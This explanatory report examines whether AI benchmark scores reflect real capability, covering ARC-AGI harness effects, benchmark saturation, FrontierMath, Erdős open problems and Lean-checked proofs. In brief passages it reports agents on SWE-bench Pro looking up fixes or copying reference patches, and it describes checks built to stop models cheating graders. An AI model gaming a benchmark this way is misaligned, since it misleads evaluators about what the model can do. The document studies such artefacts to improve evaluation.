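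### Scores on versions 2 and 3

The table shows some of the highest scores on each version. The version 3 scores come from the Foundation's own harness.

| Date | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | about 3% | |
| Late 2025 | 37.6% (Claude Opus 4.5) | |
| February 2026 | 84.6% (a Gemini model) | |
| March 2026 | | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| June 2026 | | 1.5% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| July 2026 | 90.4% (Claude Opus 5) | 30.16% (Claude Opus 5) |
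| September 2026 | 95.0% (GPT-6 Astra) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra) |

OpenAI reported the 95.0% itself in *GPT-6 Astra*, while ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives verified scores for that model on both versions. Harnesses already affected scores on version 2. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that a system from Poetiq reached 54% in late 2025 by having Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly revise its solutions. This cost $30 per puzzle, compared with $2.20 for Opus 4.5.

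Version 3 is also scored more harshly. A model's score on a level depends on how many actions it took (a) compared with a human baseline (h):

level score = (h/a)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Credit for beating the baseline is capped, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. A model that completes only the first two levels, with twice the baseline number of actions, scores (1/15 + 2/15) × 0.25 = 5%, although it has completed 40% of the levels.

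A score of 0.5% on version 3 therefore does not show that a model would fail nearly all the tasks in version 2, where another model scored 84.6%. The March models still did very badly, since a model would have earned 6.7% by completing only the easy first level of every five-level game at the baseline's efficiency.

The Foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, but this means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public set.

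### Does a change of structure make scores collapse?

In *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, Paul uses the difference between versions 2 and 3 of ARC-AGI to argue that there is a limit to what any benchmark can show. Paul argues that ranking one model above another requires a test that gives consistent results, while claiming that a model has a capability requires evidence that its performance extends beyond the benchmark.

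Paul therefore predicts that models should stay in the same order if a new version of a test keeps the old structure, for example by only rewording the questions. If the new version changes the structure, scores should collapse.

The evidence for the first half of the prediction is good. Paul reports a Kendall's τ above 0.9 across 264,761 reworded questions. This statistic compares every pair of models:

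τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

At τ = 0.9, 95% of pairs keep their order, so about two of the 45 pairs among ten models would swap. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) also found that rewording questions largely preserved rankings while lowering scores. On MMLU, 28 of 34 models did worse on the reworded questions and one did better.

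The second half has much weaker support. Paul's abstract gives two examples of scores falling on a test with a new structure. In the first, the score fell from 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified to 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, and the rankings stayed the same. That moderate drop is much like what Paul expects from a change that preserves structure. In the second, the score fell from 84.6% on version 2 of ARC-AGI to 0.37% on version 3.

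These two ARC-AGI scores appear to belong to different models. The 84.6% seems to be the score of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google system that spends extra computation on each problem. The 0.37% was the first published score of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and the Foundation later revised it to 0.40%. Comparing scores from two models can't show how far either model's score fell. The mismatch probably doesn't matter much here, because none of the four leading models in the Foundation's March results scored above 0.50%. But the size of the drop also depends on the harsher scoring.

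A more general difficulty is deciding which changes count as structural. Most people would agree that replacing puzzles with games counts, but it is much less clear whether SWE-bench Pro does. If researchers classify a change only after seeing how far scores fell, the prediction can never fail. They would need to define structure independently of the scores, then check new tests against that definition.

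The collapse was also short-lived. The best score on the Foundation's harness rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months. This doesn't seem to affect Paul's argument about evidence, since a score of 84.6% in February still gave no good reason to expect success in unfamiliar games in March. But the March scores were just as poor a guide to what models would do by September, so a collapse on a new format is weak evidence of a lasting inability.

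### New ability or practice on the format

Such a fast recovery has at least two possible explanations. The newer models may be better at working out unfamiliar rules, or their developers may have trained them on games like those in version 3.

The Foundation thinks something like the second happened with versions 1 and 2, "either incidentally or intentionally". A developer can have a model invent and solve new puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the successful reasoning. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles, enough to cover most kinds of rule that might appear in the hidden set. The model would then need much less reasoning to solve a hidden puzzle, even one it had never seen.

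As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* quotes the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think on a version 2 puzzle. The prompt presented the grids as numbers and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours, but the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC-AGI puzzles use for those numbers.

This is strong evidence that Gemini had seen ARC-AGI material in training, because nothing in the prompt linked 3 to green. But that material could have been the published puzzles or articles about them, so it doesn't prove that Google trained the model on millions of imitations or show how much familiarity raised its score. The Foundation attributes much of the progress on both versions to better reasoning.

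Developers could have practised for version 3 too. They had 25 public games from March, and the Foundation had released three in a preview in July 2025. Its official ranking is meant for models that have not been specially prepared for the test, but the Foundation can't inspect a commercial model's training data.

Some evidence suggests that the scores reflect new ability rather than recall. The hidden games differ from the public ones by design, so practice on the public games should help less than it did with the puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the Foundation attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning. Opus 5 translated the games into algebra, which testers had not seen a model do before. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra invented a compact notation for recording objects, rules and plans.

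In one set-up, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Fast learning could explain this, but so could practice. People spend many of their actions finding out what kind of game they are playing. A model trained on thousands of similar games could skip much of that exploration because it would already have learned what kinds of rules to expect.

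Results on other tests give some reason for doubt. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, the same as the model it replaced. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8% on version 3. Poolside similarly became suspicious of its coding model when a large gain on one benchmark did not appear on others. However, the index may contain little that resembles exploring an unknown game, so a real but narrow improvement could leave the score unchanged.

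A change in the test may explain a small part of the recovery. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) ("SOTA" means state of the art) announced the 1.5% score in June. At that point ARC Prize also reworded its instructions to explicitly invite models to carry notes from turn to turn. It did not retest the six earlier models, which would have cost about $40,000, so scores from before and after the change are not strictly comparable. But Opus 4.8 scored only 1.5% with the new wording, so the wording can't account for the much larger gains that followed.

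### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on one day

On the day Astra launched, the Foundation published two top scores for it on the same hidden games, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and each model selects which notes to keep for later turns. The Provider Adapter harness uses features the developer built for its own model. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and summarises long conversations to fit in the context window. OpenAI calls this summarising "compaction".

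The Foundation ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort, so its main difficulty in the Standard harness seems to have been keeping track of what it had learned. The 99.9% is the best of six results that differ by only a few points. Comparing the scores at maximum effort, 98.6% with the Provider Adapter and 62.7% with the Standard harness, is therefore a fairer measure of the harness's effect.

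OpenAI had found the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The Foundation's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from its past moves and brief notes. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in explaining away a low score, but the Foundation's own results for Astra are consistent with its explanation.

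The March collapse was therefore partly a result of the harness. On a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% both ways. The Foundation had asked researchers to build harnesses around three public games, and found that success on familiar games did not carry over to unfamiliar ones. Building a harness around known games is a form of tuning to the test. TNW reports that Opus 5, which scored 30.2% in the standard setup, cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. This result is hard to interpret without knowing whether the harness contained strategies for these particular games.

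Astra's Provider Adapter uses retained reasoning and compaction, which are not specific to ARC-AGI. OpenAI says it uses both in its own products, and other developers can turn them on. The 99.9% score is thus a reasonable measure of what Astra can do in these games when people use it as OpenAI intends. That score is more useful to an evaluator who wants to know what people could do with a model. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, because it tests them all under the same conditions.

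Sol's 7.8% is comparable to Astra's 62.7%, because both scores came from the Standard harness. Many people instead compared it with Astra's 99.9%, as TNW acknowledges it did in its launch coverage. The Foundation now reports both kinds of score, with labels. It does not regard Astra as artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as a person, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks.

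Harnesses affect other benchmarks too, usually by less. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* summarises an Epoch AI analysis in which changing the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. One model's score on GPQA's Diamond subset, which needs no agent, ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the settings.

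The company that hosts an open model can affect its score even more. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA-Diamond through some providers and below 40% through others. Epoch AI traced such gaps to faults like cut-off answers and token limits lower than advertised. A low score may therefore reflect a technical failure rather than a lack of ability.

### Do private tests stay useful for longer?

If benchmark scores rose mainly because test items leaked, tests with hidden items should stay difficult for longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) checked this in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, as part of a study of 60 text-based benchmarks, 56 public and four private. They looked for saturation, which occurs when the leading models score near the highest score any model has reached and too close together for the test to distinguish them.

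Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance could produce:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n ]

saturation = exp(−R²)

s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, and n is the number of items. The index approaches 1 as the gap between the scores disappears. If the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 88% on a test with 400 items, R is 0.42 and the index is 0.84, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high saturation.

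By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. Older benchmarks and those with fewer items tended to be more saturated. Private and public benchmarks did not differ meaningfully in saturation.

The usual formula for chance variation uses n where the index uses √n. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. With n in the example above, the index would be 0.03 instead of 0.84. When they tested this change, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, although their order stayed much the same. The claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated therefore depends heavily on this choice, while the comparison between public and private tests should depend on it less.

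That comparison is weak for a different reason, because it includes only four private benchmarks. If two of the four were saturated, the true saturation rate among private benchmarks could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The study also measured how saturated each benchmark was at one time, not how quickly it got there. Akhtar and colleagues say their results reject the idea that public benchmarks saturate faster, but the study could easily have missed a large difference.

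Still, the finding is some evidence against leaked items as the main cause of rising scores, and so are the ARC-AGI results. Akhtar and colleagues counted ARC-AGI as unsaturated, but by July 2026 Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on version 1 and 90.4% on version 2, both on hidden puzzles. Unless those puzzles leaked through the testing process, the model could not have memorized their answers.

Hidden items do not prevent tuning to a type of test. A developer who has the public examples knows the format, the scoring and roughly what kinds of problem to expect, and can train a model on many similar ones. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, allow for this in a simple model of how well an item distinguishes between AI systems:

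d = φ(θ − c)·(1 − z)

The function φ is largest when the item's difficulty θ matches the ability c of the leading systems. The exposure z runs from 0 to 1. It rises if the item leaks, if close variants are public, or if developers optimise for the test's format or scoring, so even an item that has never leaked can lose its value.

Models that have mastered a skill will all score near the top of a valid test of it, whether its items are public or private, so similar saturation on both can't distinguish mastery from tuning. The Foundation responded by making version 3's hidden games unlike its public ones. This makes tuning harder, but developers can still train models to explore small grid games in general. A better check would be to give Astra and the March models a new test with a different structure. If Astra's lead nearly disappeared, practice on the format would be the more likely explanation.

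## Mathematics problems with no published answer

The ARC Prize Foundation knows the answers to its hidden puzzles and keeps them private. In mathematics, evaluators can also use problems that nobody has solved, so there is no complete answer for a model to remember or look up. They first have to confirm that a problem is unsolved, and OpenAI staff got this wrong in October 2025.

### Ten Erdős problems that already had solutions

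The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists them on his Erdős Problems website and marks those still open. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on 11 others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then posted that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The Decoder reported that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

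Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Fortune, 2025). He had listed the problems as open because he didn't know about existing papers that solved them, and GPT-5 had found those papers. Weil later deleted his post.

GPT-5 was still useful because it found solutions that Bloom had missed, and he follows these problems more closely than almost anyone. A keyword search can easily miss a paper that states a result in different terms or proves it as a step toward another result. Finding such a paper also lets mathematicians stop working on a problem that has already been solved. But Weil presented this as evidence that GPT-5 could prove new theorems, when it was evidence that the model was good at searching the literature. Claude Opus 4.8's lookups on SWE-bench Pro raise the same issue.

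### Private problems in FrontierMath Tier 4

One way to avoid mistaking recall for capability is to write new problems and keep the answers private. In November 2024, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced hundreds of original problems that experts had written for Epoch AI. Every model scored below 2% at the time.

Epoch AI added Tier 4, the hardest part of its FrontierMath benchmark, in July 2025, when the best model scored about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

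The two scores are from different versions of the test. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports that Epoch AI found errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems, across every tier. The corrected version, released in June 2026, has 338 problems, 12 fewer than before. Scores rose on the new version, while the models stayed in roughly the same order. Some of the rise from 5% to 97.6% since July 2025 therefore comes from the corrections, but they can't account for most of it.

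The corrections also give weak evidence about recall. When Epoch AI corrected a wrong answer, a model that had memorised the wrong answer from the original set would lose credit, and a model that had worked out the right one would gain credit. Scores rose, which suggests that models had more often worked out the right answer than memorised the wrong one. But scores could also have risen because Epoch AI dropped some problems, or because correcting a faulty question can make it easier to solve.

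OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, had an unusual opportunity to train on the answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* says OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 scored problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI held back the other 20. Over two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 held-back problems (25%) and three of the other 28 (11%). The numbers are small, but if the model had relied on solutions OpenAI had access to, one would expect the opposite pattern.

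For Astra, the inflation formula gives a worst case. Suppose the corrected set has the same proportion of shared problems, and Astra remembered the answer to every one of them. Then e = 28/48 = 0.583 and r = 1, so

p = (0.976 − 0.583) / (1 − 0.583) = 0.94.

Even then, Astra would have solved about 94% of the problems by itself. OpenAI could also have used the 28 problems to decide what to train on, which would help with the held-back ones too. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored about 88% on the corrected Tier 4 in June, so a model from a company that did not fund the benchmark can also score highly.

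### Sixty-eight open problems with a fixed budget

A high score on Tier 4 shows that a model can solve very hard problems with known answers. To test whether models can solve problems that mathematicians have not, Epoch AI published a benchmark of open problems in September 2026. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open on his website. He looked for the most difficult and interesting ones, and included a problem only if its solver could expect to publish the solution in a high-level journal.

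A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

A pre-release version of Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture in the same run, but Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it because it cost $405, more than the intended $300. Astra was able to exceed that limit because OpenAI had not yet published its prices and the software measured its spending at about half the real rate.

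Epoch AI then made more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, Astra resolved five conjectures at a total cost of more than $220,000. The benchmark run had cost about $20,000.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
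| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra resolved problems 74 and 126, its two official successes, on every attempt, so those successes were not luck. Its results on the other three varied between attempts. Epoch AI ran between two and five complete attempts at 56 of the 63 conjectures that Astra never resolved.

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and is probably the oldest open problem that Erdős posed. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. If a set of n numbers is built by doubling in this way, its largest number is 0.5 × 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had found sets whose largest number was about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that this fraction could not keep shrinking towards zero, but Astra proved that it can.

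Problem 126 concerns how many different primes divide the sums of pairs from a set of n numbers. For {1, 2, 4}, the sums are 3, 5 and 6, and the primes are 2, 3 and 5. Erdős and Paul Turán proved in 1934 that the number of primes grows at least as fast as log n, and Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster. Astra showed that it grows at least as fast as √n. For a set of a million numbers, this raises the guaranteed count from about 14 to 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

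The four proofs of problem 126 seem to use three different arguments, which give lower bounds of n^(1/8), n^(1/3) and n^(1/2). The six disproofs of problem 74 also seem to use three arguments. A model reciting a stored proof would probably produce the same argument each time, so this variety is evidence that Astra worked the proofs out. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that they compared the arguments only superficially.

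### What a model can recall about an open problem

If a problem is truly open, no complete solution was in the training data. But a model may recall most of the steps towards one, such as a proof of a special case or a technique from another field that needs only a small change. Adamczewski and Bloom note that even a famous problem can be solved by a small change to known methods.

Some of this partial work is in obscure places. Quanta Magazine reports that a contributor named van Doorn shared his progress on Problem 1102 in a comment on the problem's page. A model trained on the comments on Bloom's website could reproduce part of the answer to a problem the site still lists as open.

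Unpublished work can also cause disputes. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and carries a prize of $1 million. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this.

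Mathematicians normally use earlier work, so partial recall doesn't make a proof worthless, but it does affect how much credit the model deserves for new ideas. To judge this, specialists have to compare the proof with the literature. In August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which it presented as progress on long-standing open problems. Experts who read the nearly 250-page paper over the following days told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

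For another project, First Proof, the organisers asked mathematicians for problems they had solved but whose proofs they had never published or posted online. Thirty expert referees then reviewed 39 AI submissions without knowing who had produced them, judging novelty and the accuracy of citations as well as correctness.

A mistake like the one in October 2025 is less likely with Bloom's 68 problems. By August 2026, many people had searched for solutions to the problems on his website, often with AI, so they had probably found most of the forgotten papers. Bloom also chose well-known problems, for which a published solution is less likely to go unnoticed. According to the *FrontierMath Erdős* page (2026), no model Epoch AI had tested by 29 October had a training cutoff later than June, and nobody had solved any of the 68 by then.

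### What a machine-checked proof establishes

Mathematicians can spend months checking a long proof. Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel, which tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Lean has had bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written the kernel in several languages. A bug in one version is unlikely to be in another.

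To guard against cheating, Adamczewski and Bloom also used a program called Comparator, which checks that the model has proved the exact conjecture it was given without adding any assumptions. It then runs the whole proof through the kernel again. A model has much less room to exploit this grader than the tests in a typical coding benchmark.

Lean checks a proof only against the statement written in its language, which may differ from the theorem the writer had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A careless Lean version refers to all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. That version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so nobody could prove it, but Lean still accepts it as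 a well-formed statement.

An expert can easily spot that mistake, but other mistakes are harder to find. Stating some modern theorems in Lean takes thousands of lines of definitions, and an error in a definition changes what the proof establishes.

People can disagree about a result even after it has been checked, as they do about OpenAI's proof of existence for Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four known forces. OpenAI asked five physicists to assess the proof, and Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they were satisfied that the Lean statement matched the problem. A critical blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, argues that the proof establishes a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes unless the solver also proves further properties.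 Lean can't settle this dispute, because the dispute is about which statement counts as the prize problem.

Lean does not check whether a proof is new. Anthropic used AI to write a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had proved decades earlier. A model that translated a proof from a forgotten paper into Lean would also pass Lean's check. Weil's claim would still have been wrong if OpenAI had supplied correct Lean proofs for the ten problems in October 2025.

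### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, claiming progress on 372 problems. A day later it withdrew three, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on that manuscript. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims.

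Most of the manuscripts do not have a machine-checked proof. Infobae reports that about 42% of the main results have one, while Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code. He found that for about 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. If the code for the other 252 or so theorems holds up, Lean would support the main theorem in about 35% of the manuscripts.

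Buzzard wrote on 12 November that nobody had yet systematically checked the Lean code, though he had no reason to expect it to fail. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's earlier Navier–Stokes result did not match the written paper. Hansen thinks that code does contain a solution, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

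Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Buzzard examined 30 manuscripts from the release in number theory, his own field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal check. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious, in the proofs without Lean code.

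OpenAI's collection of proofs includes one of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find even approximate answers to certain computing problems. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The Mathocalypse* that this proof has a Lean certificate, but that apparently almost no human had understood any of the proofs when they were released. The outside mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release have not endorsed the findings.

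The release also gives little information about how often the model succeeds. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. If the 372 problems were all among those 4,000, the model made significant progress on about 9%. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Some of the questions are so specialised that several mathematicians suspect the model posed them itself. If it did, it could have favoured questions it was able to answer.

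Bloom's list avoids this problem because he chose it before the release. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, or a quarter of the list, many of them through OpenAI's manuscripts. That total includes efforts with budgets much larger than $300.

### Why success on open problems is much lower

In mathematics, models with high test scores went on to produce new results, so the scores were not only recall. Astra, for example, scored 97.6% on Tier 4 and also resolved conjectures that nobody had settled before. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude's help. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, and the organisation that develops Lean expressed "full confidence" in it after running its checker. An earlier proof of such a famous problem is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

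Astra's score of 97.6% on Tier 4 was a poor predictor of its performance on open problems, where it scored 3%. Some of the difference comes from the requirement to write proofs in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the 18-page version could simply cite. A model could therefore find a correct argument but run out of money before it finished writing the Lean code.

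Selection probably explains much of the rest. The author of a Tier 4 problem has to know the answer, so at least one person can solve it with existing methods. A problem stays open only if everyone who has tried it has failed. Suppose mathematicians pose 1,000 problems, 900 of which can be solved with existing methods, and a model can solve 95% of those 900 and 3% of the other 100. It would solve about 86% of all 1,000. Once people have solved the 900, the model would score 3% on the problems that remain open.

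First Proof's results fit this explanation. Its problems came from real research and had no published answers, but their authors had already solved them with short proofs. On seven of the ten problems, at least one of four AI systems earned a passing grade.

Some problems are open mainly because few people have tried them. Bloom says that many of the Erdős problems AI solved early on were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to known techniques. He chose the 68 problems partly to exclude such cases, so the 3% figure does not apply to open problems in general, and a model could do much better on a list of neglected ones.

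Selection will also complicate later comparisons. Once solutions reach the training data of new models, Epoch AI plans to drop the solved problems and compare models on the rest. If it dropped the 17 already solved, Astra's benchmark score on the remaining 51 would be zero, because both problems it solved in that run would be gone. A new model that solved one of the 51 would then appear ahead of Astra, even if it could not have solved either of those two.

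## Criteria for telling capability from an artefact of the test

A model cannot recall a complete answer to an open problem, but few skills can be tested with unsolved problems that a computer can grade. In the other cases, researchers had to change something about the test and measure the effect on the score. The table lists the explanations they examined and the questions each check leaves unanswered.

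| Rival explanation | Check | Case | What the check cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model remembers the item's wording | Reword or disguise the item | SWE-bench Verified (Chen and colleagues) | Memory that survives the change, or a change that makes the item harder |
| The model remembers the item in any wording | Write new items of equal difficulty | GSM8K | Practice on the same type of problem |
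| The model looks up the answer | Block the web and delete later versions of the code | SWE-bench Pro | Lookup routes that stayed open |
| The answer options contain clues | Show the options without the question | WMDP-Bio | Subject knowledge that lets a model guess the question |
| The evaluator shows the model where to look | Supply the whole file, and a repaired copy | FreeBSD flaw | Prompts fitted to a flaw that is already public |
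| The grader passes wrong work or fails correct work | Have experts review the tests | SWE-bench Verified and Pro | Faults in items that nobody reviewed |
| The model has practised the format | Change the structure of the test | ARC-AGI | A harness or scoring rule that lowers the new score |
| The test leaves out part of the real task | Run a randomised trial with people | Virology Capabilities Test | Larger effects for other users or later models |
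| Someone has already published the answer | Use problems with no known solution | FrontierMath Erdős | Partial results in the literature |

Each check tests one explanation, but a score can have several causes at once. On SWE-bench Pro, agents looked up fixes and the tests also rejected correct work, so the drop after Cursor closed off lookup may reflect both. Working in a fixed order avoids some of this confusion:

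1. State what the model is supposed to be able to do, and with what tools, time and help.
2. Measure how often the grader is wrong.
3. Close off the places where the model could look up the answer.
4. Compare the score with results on fresh or altered items.
5. Have the model do the whole task, including the steps the test left out.
6. Compare scores with an outcome outside the test.

The cheaper steps mostly come first, and a fault in one of them distorts the results of those that follow.

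### Stating the claim and auditing the grading

Anthropic presented Claude Opus 4.5's 87% score on GPQA as evidence of graduate-level reasoning. In *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, Reuel notes that one reader might take this to mean the model can write a research paper, and another that it can help with high-school homework. Reuel considers GPQA, which has 448 multiple-choice questions in three sciences, too narrow a basis for a claim about graduate-level reasoning.

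Evaluators can check a claim about capability only if it specifies the tasks and the conditions. An example is the claim that a model can repair known bugs in public Python projects when given web access and a budget of $10 per bug. Looking up a fix would be part of that claimed ability and would not count against the score.

The grader's error rates allow a rough correction to the score. If the grader accepts a share a of correct answers and a share b of wrong ones, a model with a true success rate p will on average score

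S = a·p + b·(1 − p)

and therefore

p = (S − b) / (a − b).

Datacurve's audit of SWE-bench Pro estimated that the tests pass 76% of correct solutions and 8.5% of incorrect ones. At those rates, a score of 60% would correspond to a true success rate of about 76%. Correcting the score this way does not work for an agent that copies the gold patch (the benchmark's reference solution), because the tests always accept it.

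The company that hosts a model can also distort the result. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, warns that some providers silently filter requests or answers. A low score may then reflect the filter rather than the model's capability, and anyone who obtained the model's weights could run the model without the filter.

### Comparing old items with new ones

An altered item may be harder even for a model that has never seen the original. To estimate this extra difficulty, researchers can make the same kind of alteration to items that the model can't have seen. They then calculate a difference in differences:

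familiarity effect = (old items original − old items altered) − (new items original − new items altered)

Suppose altering the items lowers a model's score from 80% to 70% on the old set and from 60% to 58% on the new set. The drop is (80 − 70) − (60 − 58) = 8 points larger on the old set, so familiarity accounts for 8 points if the alteration makes both sets harder by the same amount.

"Equally harder" could mean that the alteration lowers scores on both sets by the same number of points or by the same proportion. If the proportion is the same, difficulty accounts for 2.7 points of the loss on the old items and familiarity for 7.3. The two readings give more different results when the new items are much harder than the old ones, as in the control by Chen and colleagues, where the model solved only 17% of the new items.

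In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) used clean models instead of new items for the second comparison. They reanalysed the answers of 47 public models and 74 versions of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained under known conditions, most of them on test questions. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible ending to a passage, even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrased items. Without a control, this drop would have looked like contamination. After they subtracted the clean models' loss, the average effect was 18.7 points for the standard contaminated models. For two models trained only on the official practice data, it was −1.2 points, close to zero.

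Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, examine how wrong the assumption of equal difficulty can be before the conclusion changes. They use a bank of private items as the control and let the extra difficulty differ between the two sets by up to ρ points. In the example above, with ρ = 3, the estimate of 8 points becomes a range from 5 to 11, before allowing for sampling error.

A more serious limit is that comparing original questions with paraphrases can miss most of the accuracy gained by training on the originals. In another experiment, Opoku and Banahene trained four models on the public wording of GSM8K questions. Accuracy rose by 25 points on that wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen, so the comparison would reveal only the 6-point difference. They estimate that it misses 76% of the effect, with an interval from 50% to 113%. The paraphrases kept the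 numbers and the answer, so a model that had learned the answer could often still give it.

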